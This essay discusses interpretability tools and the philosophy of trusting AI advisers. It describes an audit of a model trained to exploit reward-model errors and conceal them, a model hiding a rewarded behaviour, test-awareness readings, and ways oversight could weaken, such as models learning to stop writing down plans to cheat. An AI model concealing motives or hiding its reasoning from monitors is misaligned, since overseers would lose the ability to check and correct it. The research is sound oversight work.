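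This training doesn't reward a description for being true, or even readable, so the two copies could in principle develop a private code that looked like English but meant something else. To test for this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their parts and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

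The descriptions contain many false details. In one case, the model was reading about Korean historical records, and the description included a particular chronicle that was not in the text. Broad themes were right more often than details, and so were claims that recurred at several neighbouring words. Researchers can catch an invented chronicle by checking the text, but they have no comparable way to catch an invented claim about what the model intended.

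### A test with a planted motive

Researchers can get round this problem by studying a model in which they have planted a secret. In one such test, they gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 made-up documents about a fictitious University of Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed errors of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. For example, reward models supposedly gave higher scores to recipes with chocolate and lower scores to advice to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and hide that it was exploiting them.

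An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then investigated the model. It could talk to the model and, in some versions of the test, read descriptions of its internal activity. To succeed, the agent had to establish that the model knew its odd habits exploited known errors in reward models, not just find a habit such as putting chocolate in an omelette recipe. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the agent succeeded 12 to 15 percent of the time when it had the descriptions, without seeing any of the training data. When it didn't have them, it succeeded less than 3 percent of the time, even with other tools for studying internal activity.

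This is real progress, because the tool brought out a motive that the model was trained to conceal. But a clean audit would be weak reassurance. Suppose a laboratory thinks there is a 50 percent chance that its agent has a hidden motive, and that an audit would find such a motive 15 percent of the time and never raise a false alarm. A clean audit would lower its estimate only to about 46 percent. Ten audits would have about an 80 percent chance of finding the motive. In practice, however, the laboratory might get ten different explanations and have no answer key to check them against.

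The researchers also had two advantages that the laboratory would lack. A model processes text in a series of layers, and they read the activity just before the midpoint because earlier work had found traces of this motive there. When they read a later layer, the descriptions mentioned individual habits but not the motive behind them. Somebody looking for an unknown motive would not know which layer to read. People had also put this motive into words before the model learned it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a model may be unable to express some of its internal information in language, such as the trigger for a secretly planted behaviour.

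### Changing the internal state

An accurate description should also predict what happens when someone changes the state it describes. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a rhyme about a man who grabs a carrot, it usually ends with "rabbit". Descriptions of its activity mentioned a rabbit before it had begun the second line. The researchers edited the description, replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" and "carrots" with "cheese". They turned both versions back into activations and added the difference between them to the model's own activity. With a strong enough change, "mouse" and "house" became the most common rhymes, although the method worked only about half the time.

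That edit contained the word "mouse", so it may have just pushed the model towards saying it. A second experiment avoided this problem. A user asked for an odd number, but the model's background instructions revealed that it would be rewarded for even ones. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activity to match, the model gave odd numbers much more often. A random change had less effect. The word "penalty" doesn't name a number, so the result suggests that the description had captured something the model used to choose its answer. But the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it on the public version of the model.

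Researchers can also test descriptions of a model's internal activity against its later behavior. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes replied to English messages in another language. In five such conversations, each involving a different language, the descriptions referred to the right language well before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned others. This led the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a message translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and they later found such examples. This is especially good evidence because the researchers could check the prediction against the training data, which is outside the model.

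Nobody can directly check whether a model thinks it is being tested, so the researchers varied the circumstances to see whether the readings changed as expected. Signs of test awareness appeared in 16 percent of records from a test of destructive behaviour and on 26 percent of problems from a coding benchmark, but in less than 1 percent of real conversations. The signs became more common when the researchers strengthened the relevant internal state and less common when they weakened it. Across 11 tests, making the prompts more realistic never increased the signs.

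These results support comparisons between situations, but the readings are not a precise measure of what a model believes. On the blackmail test, the descriptions revealed test awareness less often than the model's own words did. The tool writes hundreds of words for each activation, so the researchers sampled only 50 points in responses thousands of words long. An overseer who samples this sparsely can easily miss a brief thought.

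### How oversight could weaken

Written reasoning and internal activity are useful to overseers partly because of how people currently build AI systems. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines how this could change. They published the study in May 2026 for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, and based it on a literature review, their own analysis, and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profit organisations and universities.

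UK AISI's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, identifies four "surfaces" that overseers can observe: a model's internal activations, its chain of thought, its actions in the outside world and its communication with other AI systems. Existing methods largely work well on today's systems, but the study found more than twenty ways they could degrade and concluded that newer methods are not mature enough to make up for the loss. Because developers don't routinely track many of the properties they rely on, some of the loss could go unnoticed.

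The experts disagreed on several points that affect how a laboratory should prepare:

| Point of disagreement | What depends on it |
|---|---|
| Will models that reason entirely in their internal state replace those that reason in text? | Whether written reasoning remains available to monitor |
| Is it enough to watch a system's actions and block or undo suspicious ones? | How much evidence a laboratory needs about the system's aims before using it |
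| Do staged opportunities to misbehave provide meaningful evidence? | How much weight a clean test result deserves |
| Will a model trained to be honest and open stay so in real use? | Whether a laboratory can rely on the model's own reports |

The study's forecasts are judgements rather than measurements, and its ratings of likelihood and severity apply only to the period before AI fully automates AI research. Taylor, writing in a personal capacity, calls present oversight "pretty decent". Later evidence is nevertheless in line with the study's concerns. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues from competing AI companies and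 other organisations had already called monitoring written reasoning a "new and fragile opportunity".

Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers keep the most informative and fragile sources of evidence out of training. Suppose a laboratory penalises its agent whenever the monitor finds a plan to cheat. The agent may learn to stop cheating, or it may learn to stop writing its plans down. Either way, the monitor would stop finding such plans. If the laboratory keeps its readings of the agent's internal activity out of training, it can use them to tell which happened, provided the readings don't fail for the same reasons as the monitor.

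### From full explanation to useful monitors

A complete account of how a model works would come closer to verification. In principle, an overseer who understood every part of the mechanism could establish that it contained no hidden plan, rather than just fail to find one. Anthropic's interpretability team long pursued such an account by breaking models into components that people could understand.

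In December 2026, Lindsey wrote that complete explanation had proved difficult and that the team was shifting towards safety work that could bring benefits within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Translating internal activity into text has been easier. Anthropic used it to audit Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview before their release, but in May 2026 it was still too expensive for large-scale monitoring during training. Such tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary defence.

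This shift is sensible, but it gives up some of the independence that made a proof kernel useful, because the translator is a language model about as complicated as the one it describes. Monitors that read written reasoning have the same drawback. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) notes that developers often build these monitors from their own internal models. It calls for independent evaluators to test whether the monitors cover every internal use, would detect a rogue system and can themselves be trusted. As with any chain of checkers, the laboratory eventually has to rely on one that has not itself been checked. UK AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) says the limits of monitoring techniques in general are poorly understood.

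A reading of the agent's internal activity is most useful to the laboratory when it reveals a possible problem. If it suggests that the agent left a danger out of its advice, the engineers can look for that danger by other means, and a false alarm only wastes their time. If the reading reveals no problem, they have nothing further to check. They can treat that result as evidence that the advice is candid only if they trust that the reading is accurate and leaves out nothing important. The tests support that trust for motives that researchers planted and for states they knew how to change, but any motive the agent has may be unlike these.

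## Believing a source that cannot be checked

The agent has told the laboratory that it would be safe to train a successor. The engineers have run every check they can think of and found no reason to doubt this, but the checks don't establish it, so the engineers have to decide whether to take the agent's word. Philosophers call a statement "testimony" if a hearer may learn something from it on the speaker's word, whether the speaker is a witness in court or a neighbour who mentions that the shop is shut.

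People know many things, including their own birthdays, only because someone told them. David Hume wrote that no kind of reasoning is "more common, more useful, and even necessary to human life" than reasoning from testimony, as Gelfert (2018) notes in *Testimony*. Most philosophers agree that people can learn from what others tell them, but disagree about what justifies believing it.

### Evidence of reliability or a default right

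Hume thought experience justifies believing what others tell us. People have found that other people's reports usually match the facts, so they can infer that the next report probably will too. Philosophers call this view reductionism because it reduces learning from testimony to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that these reasons must not rest on more testimony.

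Thomas Reid, a contemporary of Hume, thought that people need no such inference. He held that people naturally tend to tell the truth, to believe what they hear, and to sense when they should not. C. A. J. Coady and other anti-reductionists have since defended a default right to believe what people say unless there is a reason for doubt. New information can provide such a reason. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) imagines someone resting in a parked car with his eyes closed while a person nearby describes the make and colour of each passing car. The listener may reasonably believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold.

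Critics reply that a default right to believe a source makes people too gullible. In one example, aliens drop a notebook that seems to be in English and to record that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The finder has no particular reason to doubt the notebook, but it would be rash to believe it, because he doesn't know whether aliens keep honest diaries, write fiction or use these words as English speakers do.

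Coady pressed the opposite objection against reductionism, that nobody has checked enough testimony to justify relying on all of it. To confirm that people's reports are generally true, someone would have to verify a good share of what they have heard about history, medicine and distant countries, and few people have verified much of it. Asking others to confirm these reports does not help, because if Bill vouches for Alice and Carly vouches for Bill, someone still has to vouch for Carly.

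Elizabeth Fricker replies that nobody needs to defend testimony as a whole. People are excellent sources on which music they like and often poor ones on politics, so it makes little sense to ask how reliable testimony is in general. On Fricker's local version of reductionism, the hearer needs reasons to believe the particular speaker on the particular subject, and monitors the speaker for signs of dishonesty or incompetence. For example, someone whose friend has announced several new pets, and who has then seen them, has good reason to believe the next announcement. Goldman adds that even small children may get evidence of this kind, since a child who hears a parent talk about the cat can often see both the cat and the parent looking at it.

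This answers the objection but raises other problems. A traveller who asks a stranger the way to a hotel has almost no evidence about the stranger, yet seems justified in following the directions. Some psychological research also suggests that people are poor at recognising false statements, in which case monitoring speakers may achieve very little. Fricker accepts an exception for young children, who may believe their parents without having reasons to.

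Fricker's version is the most useful for the laboratory, because the engineers also have to decide whether to believe one source on one subject. The standard is hard for the agent to meet, since the engineers have checked many of its statements about code but none about successors.

The default right offers them little help, even if Reid and Coady are correct about people. Reid based it on people's natural tendency to tell the truth. A language model learns from text that people wrote, much of it sincere, but further training may reward it for answers that people approve of, which are not always true. Some philosophers would not call its statements testimony. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a thesis on the subject, points out that the usual definitions require an intention to communicate, which present AI systems probably lack. It proposes treating AI systems as if they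 were human testifiers, as a scientist might use a model that resembles the real thing in some respects. That seems sensible, provided that one keeps asking how AI systems differ from human testifiers.

Trusting an AI system may differ from trusting a person in how well users can monitor it. *Caveat Usor*, a short paper on trust in AI, recommends that users stop questioning a system that works well but stay disposed to start again when signs of failure appear. People have had a lifetime of practice at noticing when someone sounds evasive or out of their depth, but much less practice with AI systems, whose signs of failure may differ from one model to the next.

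### Research that nobody can check alone

*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that serious research depends on other people's word all the time. Its main example is a particle physics experiment that measured how often a beam of light produced short-lived "charmed" particles. The report had 99 authors. The researchers spent about 50 person-years building equipment and improving the accelerator, and about 50 more collecting data. Five groups in different places then examined over two million pictures, measured 300,000 events that looked interesting, and found 47 that involved charmed particles.

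William Bugg, one of the physicists, told Hardwig that no single university or national laboratory could have done the experiment. Many of the authors would not know how the team had arrived at a particular number in the article. They were all experimentalists, so they could not revise the theory if their results required it, and most theorists could not have run the experiment. Some philosophers call this opaque epistemic dependence, meaning dependence on work one lacks the expertise to check.

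Hardwig argues that a person can have good reasons to believe something if he has good reasons to think that somebody else has good reasons to believe it. A physicist need not have seen the pictures that another group measured if he has good reason to think that the group measured them properly. Either individuals can know things without having the evidence for them, or only the team as a whole knows them, and Hardwig leaves that choice to the reader. He rejects the idea that a rational person always thinks for himself, because someone who tried to do so on every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs.

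A physicist can ask other experts whether a colleague is competent, but Hardwig says this has "only extended and refined" the dependence. He also observes that accusations of bias or bad faith matter more when they come from a layperson than from a peer. A peer can test a biased colleague's arguments and will probably expose the bias, but a layperson has to accept or reject the arguments based on what he knows about the person making them.

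In a second paper, published in 1991, Hardwig concluded that the scientific community has "no alternative to trust, including trust in the character of its ..." (quoted in Kappel 2014, *Believing on Trust*). Competence is not enough, because a brilliant colleague who invents data can ruin a result that 98 honest people worked on.

Kappel finds this puzzling. If each physicist has good evidence that the others did their work properly, then a chain of justified beliefs connects them, and it is unclear what trust adds. He thinks Hardwig's argument matters most where they lack such evidence and believe one another anyway. Kappel suggests that they can still gain knowledge if they believe selectively and stop when warning signs appear. The quality of the selection is then crucial, because a team that believed every colleague, honest or not, would often be right but would not know which of its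 results to keep.

Machery (2025), in *Science Without Trust*, denies that science needs trust at all. A baseball manager knows that even the best hitters fail more often than they succeed. Ty Cobb, who has the best career average, managed .366. The manager therefore doesn't assume that a hitter will hit the ball, only that he can and will try, and chooses the line-up on that basis. Scientists can treat a colleague's report in the same way. They can act on it as something that might well be true, because the colleague is able to give well-founded reports and is trying to. (This is weaker than reliance as defined earlier, which assumes that the thing relied on will perform as needed.)

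Machery describes a senior scientist who discovered that her postdoctoral researcher had made up some exciting data. She had wanted to believe the findings and had stopped reviewing his original data, and the discovery shook her belief that research is "a sacred trust". Machery advises that she can carry on without trust, as long as she chooses collaborators by genuine signs of competence and good intentions. This is good advice, but following it still requires her to judge their character. The researcher could have produced honest data but did not try to, and she had failed to assess his intentions.

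If the agent does part of an experiment, the other researchers depend on it much as the physicists depended on the people who measured the pictures. The researchers can learn a good deal from tests about whether the agent can give sound reports, but it is much harder to establish whether it is trying to. It is also debatable whether a machine has the sort of character Hardwig's argument requires, a problem the philosopher Inkeri Koskinen has raised for science that uses AI.

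### Five kinds of evidence about an expert

Hardwig calls a layperson's dependence on experts blind. Goldman thinks this goes too far, because a novice who can't assess an expert's reasons may still have other reasons to think the expert is probably right. He considers a novice who must choose between two experts who disagree, and lists five kinds of evidence the novice could use: the experts' arguments, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by third parties, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Suppose the agent says the successor would be safe and an outside critic says it would not.

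Experts' arguments are of limited help to a novice, who cannot judge most of the premises. But if the novice sees one expert answer every point while the other never manages to respond, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that quick, polished replies are weaker evidence, since a well-coached witness can give them too.

People usually need knowledge to reply well to objections, so their good replies are a reason to believe them. A language model can write a fluent reply to almost any objection within seconds, even a correct one, so the agent always having an answer is only weak evidence that it is right. In Kenton and colleagues' debate training, a critic facing a weak judge even invented quotations. The engineers can still look up a quotation or a date, and if the source gets such details wrong, they have reason to doubt the rest.

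The agreement of other experts matters only to the extent that they judged independently. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so hearing them agree with him gives a novice no further evidence that he is right.

The reasoning is easier to see with numbers. Suppose an expert endorses 80 percent of the true claims she considers and 20 percent of the false ones. Her endorsement multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 80/20, or 4. How much a second expert's agreement adds depends on how often he would agree with her when she is right and when she is wrong:

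| The second expert | Agrees when she is right | Agrees when she is wrong | Combined effect on the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows her | 100% | 100% | × 4 |
| Follows her now and then, regardless of the truth | 40% | 40% | × 4 |
| Looks critically at her reasons | 90% | 60% | × 6 |
| Judges entirely independently | 80% | 20% | × 16 |

The expert in the second row adds nothing by agreeing, because he is no more likely to agree when she is right than when she is wrong. This may be surprising, since he often doesn't endorse what she endorses and so doesn't look like a follower. A second copy of the agent may be like him, agreeing or not depending on how someone words the question. Even models from different developers share many errors, so endorsements from many models could also add much less than they seem to.

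In *When experts disagree*, the philosopher David Coady argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that Goldman's formal argument for it depends on an illegitimate assumption. The principle might fail if a guru's followers compared several gurus carefully before choosing him, since their choice would be evidence that he is worth listening to. Similarly, if ten well-run laboratories had each tested a range of agents and picked this one, their choice would be evidence in its favor, but copies of the agent made no such choice.

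Third parties can also assess the experts, and Goldman counts degrees and professional qualifications as such assessments. A qualification means that established experts found the candidate competent, and it is useful because human abilities tend to go together. A doctor who passed her examinations can probably also read a chart, remember what the patient said a minute ago and admit when a case is beyond her. An AI system might get a higher mark in the same examinations but lack one of these other abilities, so its mark supports a narrower conclusion. A very capable system may also know more than its examiners, which is rarely true of doctors taking their examinations.

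A source's interests are often the easiest thing for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found that 38 percent of studies sponsored by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Dishonesty need not explain all of the difference, since interests can affect which questions researchers ask and how they read their results.

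An AI system may not be a neutral source even though it has no financial interests of its own, because its developer has investors and competitors and decides what the system learns. A laboratory that wants to train a successor may have unintentionally built an agent that tends to approve of successors. If the agent has aims of its own, nobody can find them in a register of interests. Goldman thinks the hardest bias for a novice to detect is one that affects a whole field, because every expert the novice might consult shares it. A bias in a widely used model could be as hard to detect for the same reason.

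Goldman considers track records potentially the best evidence of the five. He argues that novices can use them, even without the expertise to judge an expert's answers when they are given, because a question that is hard at one time can be easy at another. Only an astronomer can work out today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on April 22, 2130, but anyone in Santa Fe on that day will be able to see whether it happens. Someone who repeatedly gets such predictions right must know something that others don't, even if the novice has no idea how the predictions are made. A novice can likewise see that an engine starts after a mechanic has repaired it, and the mechanic is unlikely to have found the right repair among thousands of possibilities by luck.

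The agent can build a record of this kind by making forecasts. The engineers can ask it how much computing time a job will need, or which test a smaller model will fail, and wait for the result. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) lists falsifiability among the properties that AI sources must have if people are to trust them, along with competence and good intellectual conduct. Overseers can test a definite prediction, such as "the successor will refuse these 200 requests", much more easily than a general claim such as "the successor would be safe". But the 200 refusals may have little to do with whatever would make the successor dangerous.

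Goldman also allows novices to judge students by their teachers' track records. If a mechanic has proved her skill, people she trained are probably skilled too. The same inference from one AI model to the next is less secure, because the new model may be able to do things its predecessor could not.

### How far to defer

Engineers who accept, on good evidence, that the agent knows more than they do about a subject may still have their own views on it. Linda Zagzebski holds that an authority's judgement should replace a person's own reasons, so a patient with a good doctor should stop weighing her own theory of the illness. Other philosophers, including Jennifer Lackey and Katherine Dormandy, think a person should add the authority's judgement to the reasons she already has, often as a very strong one.

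Zagzebski's main argument is about track records. If the agent is right on 90 percent of a set of yes-or-no questions and the statistician on 70 percent, with independent errors, they will disagree on 34 percent of the questions. The statistician's accuracy across the whole set will be 80 percent if she sides with herself in a random half of those disagreements, and 90 percent if she always sides with the agent. Each time she sides with herself, she is more likely to be wrong than if she had sided with the agent.

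This is a good argument for adopting the agent's answers. It does not follow that her own opinion is useless:

| | Share of questions | Chance that the agent is right |
|---|---|---|
| The statistician agrees with the agent | 66% | 95% |
| The statistician disagrees | 34% | 79% |

If she discards her opinion, she will be 90 percent confident in every answer. If she keeps it, she will give the same answers but know that about one in five of those she disagrees with is wrong, so she can spend her time investigating those. Adding her reasons to the agent's would do harm only if she gave her own too much weight, which people often do.

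She may also know something the agent does not. If a technician told her over lunch that he had replaced the sensors in March, the agent could be right about the logs and wrong about the 40 cases. The agent's past accuracy would be a poor reason to disregard what he said, because it was measured on questions where she and the agent had the same information.

Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, applies both views to machines. He argues that some AI systems could count as epistemic authorities, because they are in a much better position than their users to get certain questions right. He then asks whether their answers should replace the users' own reasons, and finds this more attractive for AI than for people in some ways, since a system does not get tired and may have fewer conflicts of interest. (The second advantage is doubtful if its developer has an interest in the answer.)

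However, Lange thinks the usual objections to replacement are also stronger for AI. A user who is impressed by a system's record may assume that it has already considered everything she knows. If her whole community gets its information from similar systems, she may never meet the evidence that they are wrong. And a doctor who abandons his own diagnosis for that of an opaque system gives up his own reasons and gets no others in return. Lange adds that AI systems show no hesitation or self-doubt to warn their users. That is less true of current models, many of which express doubt freely, but this is a useful warning only if they express doubt more often when they are wrong.

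Lange therefore prefers to treat an AI system's answer as one reason among others. The user should normally accept the answer of a system with proven authority, but should hold back or reconsider in four situations:

1. The question lies outside the field in which people have tested the system.
2. There is evidence of bias or recurring errors.
3. A person or another system of similar reliability disagrees.
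4. The user has reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

He argues that this keeps experts in practice, gives people a reason independent of moral or political values to oversee AI systems, and explains why it can be rational to distrust one. He concludes that few current systems will easily meet the requirements for authority. Medical imaging systems come close when they have a narrow task, thorough clinical trials and doctors who can question an odd result.

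In practice, the rule is closer to replacement than Lange suggests. When none of the four situations applies, the user defers, and defenders of replacement also allow people to stop deferring when they learn that an authority is unreliable. The main difference is that Lange's rule requires users to keep forming their own opinions while they defer. A statistician who had stopped forming opinions about sensors would not notice that she had a reason the agent had missed. But it may be hard to find people who will think conscientiously for years about questions on which they will nearly always accept the agent's answer.

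Under the rule, the engineers should not simply defer to the agent's advice about a successor, because no one has tested the agent in that field. They can still count the advice as a reason, but the rule does not specify how much weight to give it.

### Confirming a source by relying on it

A track record is only as reliable as the method people use to compile it. The philosopher William Alston asked how anyone could establish that the senses are reliable. A person could note many occasions when something looked like a cup and was one, and conclude that her eyes work well. But she found out that it was a cup by looking at it or touching it, which also relies on the senses. Alston called this epistemic circularity. To accept the premises, she has to rely on the source whose reliability she is trying to establish, even though the conclusion is not itself a premise, as it would be in an ordinary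 circular argument.

Alston did not think this makes such arguments worthless. If her eyes really are reliable, her beliefs about the cups are justified, and she may be justified in drawing the conclusion too. But an unreliable source can pass the same test. A fortune-teller could gaze into a crystal ball to find out whether its earlier predictions had come true, and the ball might show a perfect record.

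Something similar could happen to an AI adviser without anyone noticing. Suppose it makes 1,000 forecasts and 700 are right. If the laboratory checks every outcome itself, the adviser will score 70 percent. Now suppose the laboratory checks only 600, finds that 420 were right, and relies on the adviser's own reports for the other 400. If the adviser sincerely reports that all 400 were right, it will score 820 out of 1,000, or 82 percent. The more outcomes the laboratory takes from such reports, the higher the adviser's score will be.

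The engineers can ask of each entry in the record whether it could have counted against the agent if the agent had been wrong:

| How the laboratory learned the outcome | Could it have exposed a mistake? |
|---|---|
| A proof kernel checked the agent's theorem | Yes |
| An electricity meter that the agent cannot alter measured the power it had forecast | Yes |
| A statistician judged the analysis, having learned her methods from the agent | Only some mistakes |
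| Another copy of the agent graded the work | Rarely, if it shares the agent's beliefs |
| The agent reported that the project had gone well | Only if it noticed the mistake and admitted it |

The statistician's case may become the most common. If she has spent years reading the agent's analyses, they have partly shaped her sense of what a good analysis looks like, even though she is a separate person and may be entirely sincere. She will then tend to approve work that shows the habits she picked up from the agent, including its bad ones. A laboratory can limit this by keeping some outside reviewers who learned the subject in another way.

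It would be unreasonable to ask for a record with no circularity, because whoever reads the meter has to trust her own eyes and memory. Coliva (2025), in *Hinge trust*, argues that trust comes before distrust and is foundational to testimony. Perhaps some trust has to come before any evidence for it. But the engineers can start by trusting their senses, their instruments and one another, and use these to test the agent without assuming that it is reliable.

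The advice about a successor makes this independence hard to keep. If the agent recommends against training and the laboratory agrees, there will be no result to show whether the advice was sound. If the agent recommends training and the laboratory does so, the successor may soon be doing work that only it or the agent can assess. It would help if the engineers wrote down beforehand what they would count as evidence that the advice was wrong, and how they would find it without asking the agent or the successor.

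## Whether AI systems can be trusted or only relied on

Suppose the laboratory takes the agent's advice, trains the successor and comes to regret it. If a human adviser had given the same advice carelessly, the engineers could demand an explanation, blame her and feel let down. They might feel let down by the agent too, but it is not obvious that this makes more sense than feeling let down by a thermometer, which, under Baier's distinction between trust and reliance, people only rely on. The question matters for oversight because accountability is one reason people can depend on each other's unchecked work.

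### An adviser that cannot answer for its work

Most philosophers who write about collaboration in science agree with Hardwig that it requires trust. Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, accepts this and argues that it no longer fits what scientists do. Her argument has five steps:

1. Researchers depend on work that they lack the expertise to check.
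2. This is acceptable only if they have good grounds for thick trust in somebody who takes responsibility for the work.
3. Only an agent who can answer for its actions can take responsibility.
4. AI systems are not such agents, and nobody understands them well enough to take full, informed responsibility for how they work.
5. Researchers nevertheless depend on AI systems whose workings they cannot check.

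If this is right, part of today's science depends on AI in a way that the accepted view does not allow. Koskinen concludes that philosophers have no satisfactory account of how science can depend on AI, not that scientists should stop using it.

Thick trust matters partly because even a brilliant colleague can invent data, as Hardwig pointed out. Researchers also make choices that involve values, as the philosopher Torsten Wilholt has stressed. For example, a statistician must decide how odd a sensor reading has to be before she discards it. She risks discarding good data if her rule is too strict and keeping bad data if it is too lax, and which mistake is worse depends on how people will use the result. Her colleagues have to trust her to choose acceptably.

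Scientists have long used instruments they do not understand. A biologist may not know how her microscope's software sharpens an image, but its designers know and can answer for it, so she trusts them when she relies on the microscope. She could also learn how it works. AI systems can have what Paul Humphreys called essential opacity, which means that people, including both developers and users, could never know everything relevant about how the system reached its result, given their limited abilities.

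The problem does not arise when an AI system only suggests an idea that people then justify in some other way. The agent's theorem is an example, because its justification is a proof that a kernel has checked. But the case for accepting the agent's analysis and advice rests partly on its judgement.

### Reliability without trust

One approach is to ask only whether a system is reliable. *Grounds for Trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) develops such a theory, computational reliabilism, for computer simulations. It borrows an example from Goldman. If a reliable espresso machine made a good cup today, tomorrow's will probably be good too, but we couldn't infer this if a bad machine had made today's cup by luck. Similarly, a researcher may believe a simulation's result if the simulation produces trustworthy results most of the time, even when no human could follow all its steps.

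Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- Researchers check that the program solves its equations correctly and compare its results with measurements.
- They build models with different structures and see whether these give the same result.
- They consider the history of successes and failures.
- They consult experts, although expert opinion is a rather weak source on its own.

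Durán has since extended the theory to a broader range of algorithms. The theory also requires researchers to have reasons to think their methods of checking are reliable, which creates a chain of methods. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where the chain ends.

Koskinen thinks this describes current practice well but ignores trust and responsibility. That objection will not persuade anyone who doubts that relying on a machine requires thick trust. Her point about values is harder to answer. Two systems for spotting faulty sensors might both be right 95 percent of the time, but one might err mostly by discarding good readings and the other mostly by keeping bad ones. Their accuracy does not settle which is acceptable, and if the balance between the two kinds of error emerged during training, perhaps nobody chose it.

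*Of opaque oracles* offers AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, as a counterexample to Koskinen. Nobody fully understands how it arrives at a prediction, but researchers can compare its predictions with shapes that laboratories have measured. According to the paper, what matters is whether such tests have established the system's reliability for the use in question and whether the researchers who ran them deserve trust. Thick trust therefore still has a place, but as trust in the testers. This seems right for AlphaFold2, and for the agent's code, which engineers can sample. It does not help with advice about successors, because there is no collection of known outcomes to test that advice against.

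### Quasi-agents and extended agents

The philosopher Ronald Giere described the Hubble Space Telescope as part of a large system of people and equipment that produces knowledge. He held that only the people in it are agents, because only they can deserve praise or blame. This works for a telescope because it is somebody's job to understand each part, but nobody can do that job for an opaque AI system. Koskinen suggests that such a system becomes a "quasi-agent" that researchers depend on as they would a colleague, although it cannot answer for its results. This accurately describes the laboratory's agent but does not solve the problem of depending on it.

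A scientist and an AI system might also form a single extended agent, with the scientist answering for both. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued that a notebook can be part of its owner's mind if she uses it much as other people use their memories. Orestis Palermos and Duncan Pritchard accept extended agents only if the person can respond when something goes wrong. Koskinen doubts that the user of an opaque classifier can. Researchers designed a small printed patch that made image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier called a seagull a toaster, but might not notice if it confused two kinds of gull.

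Clark drops the requirement to monitor, arguing that people do not monitor their own memories either. Koskinen replies that in science they do, since historians don't accept recollections as evidence without question. A scientist who uses an ordinary instrument without thinking can also stop and explain how it works, or find someone who can. Calling the human and the AI one agent would not make the laboratory's engineers better at assessing the advice, nearly all of which would come from the AI, which cannot be held accountable for it.

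### People's minds are opaque too

Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, objects that taking responsibility for something does not require understanding everything that goes on inside it. It is enough to be able to design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Parents are responsible for the damage a three-year-old does, although they cannot trace what happens in the child's brain. Scientists do not fully know what produces their own judgements either, so if responsibility required full understanding, they could not take responsibility even for their own work.

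The example of the child proves less than Peters needs it to. A parent who pays for a window their child broke gives the neighbours no reason to believe what the child tells them. Similarly, a developer might accept full liability for its agent's advice while having little idea whether the advice is good. Liability would give the developer a reason to be careful, but care may not be enough to ensure good advice.

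His comparison with scientists' minds is stronger. Koskinen answers that scientists must justify their claims publicly with reasons that others can examine, even if other reasons first persuaded them. A second reply, *Living with Uncertainty* (Peters, 2024), argues that AI systems can meet this standard too. A neuroradiologist might support a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques in a brain scan and citing her training and past accuracy. Software can similarly highlight the parts of a scan that most affected a classifier's diagnosis. Developers can then test the highlighting by masking those parts and checking whether the classifier becomes less accurate.

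Peters is right that opacity alone does not disqualify a source. But the neuroradiologist's reasons are useful because other doctors know what plaques mean and can judge whether the scan supports her diagnosis. The laboratory's engineers can use the agent's reasons when they can assess them in the same way. Otherwise, they still depend on the agent, however clearly it explains itself. Peters also proposes treating trust as a matter of degree, so that AI-based research might deserve trust, but less than research by people alone. That suits the laboratory better than a single verdict on the agent, because the engineers have far more reason to accept its code than its advice.

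### Whether a model believes its own statements

In *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, Pritchard (2026) accepts that text-generating AI systems are usually right, but denies that anyone should trust them, either as people trust one another or as they trust a parachute.

He argues against trusting AI systems as we trust people, starting from the minimal condition that informants present what they believe to be true. He uses Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist whose job requires her to teach evolution, and who teaches it well. Her pupils can rely on her lessons, but a pupil who gave up creationism because of them might well feel betrayed on learning that she believed none of what she taught.

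According to Pritchard, a language model cannot meet even this condition. It learned to mimic human reasoning from vast amounts of human writing, but he holds that it does not understand the language it produces, and so can neither believe nor disbelieve its own statements. He concludes that it is more like a thermometer than a liar, and that people who trust it as they would a person are mistaken.

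The weak point in Pritchard's argument is the claim that models do not understand. He relies largely on other writers for it and notes "some dissent". He points out that tiny changes that people cannot see in an image can make a system describe it wrongly. This is good evidence that the system processes images differently from people, but human vision is also subject to illusions, and these do not show that people cannot see. He also observes that models usually withdraw a false statement as soon as a user objects. Training that rewarded agreement with users could produce this habit even in a system that had beliefs. Learning by imitation does not settle the matter either, since a model first trained to predict human text has now solved the invariant subspace problem, which no human had solved.

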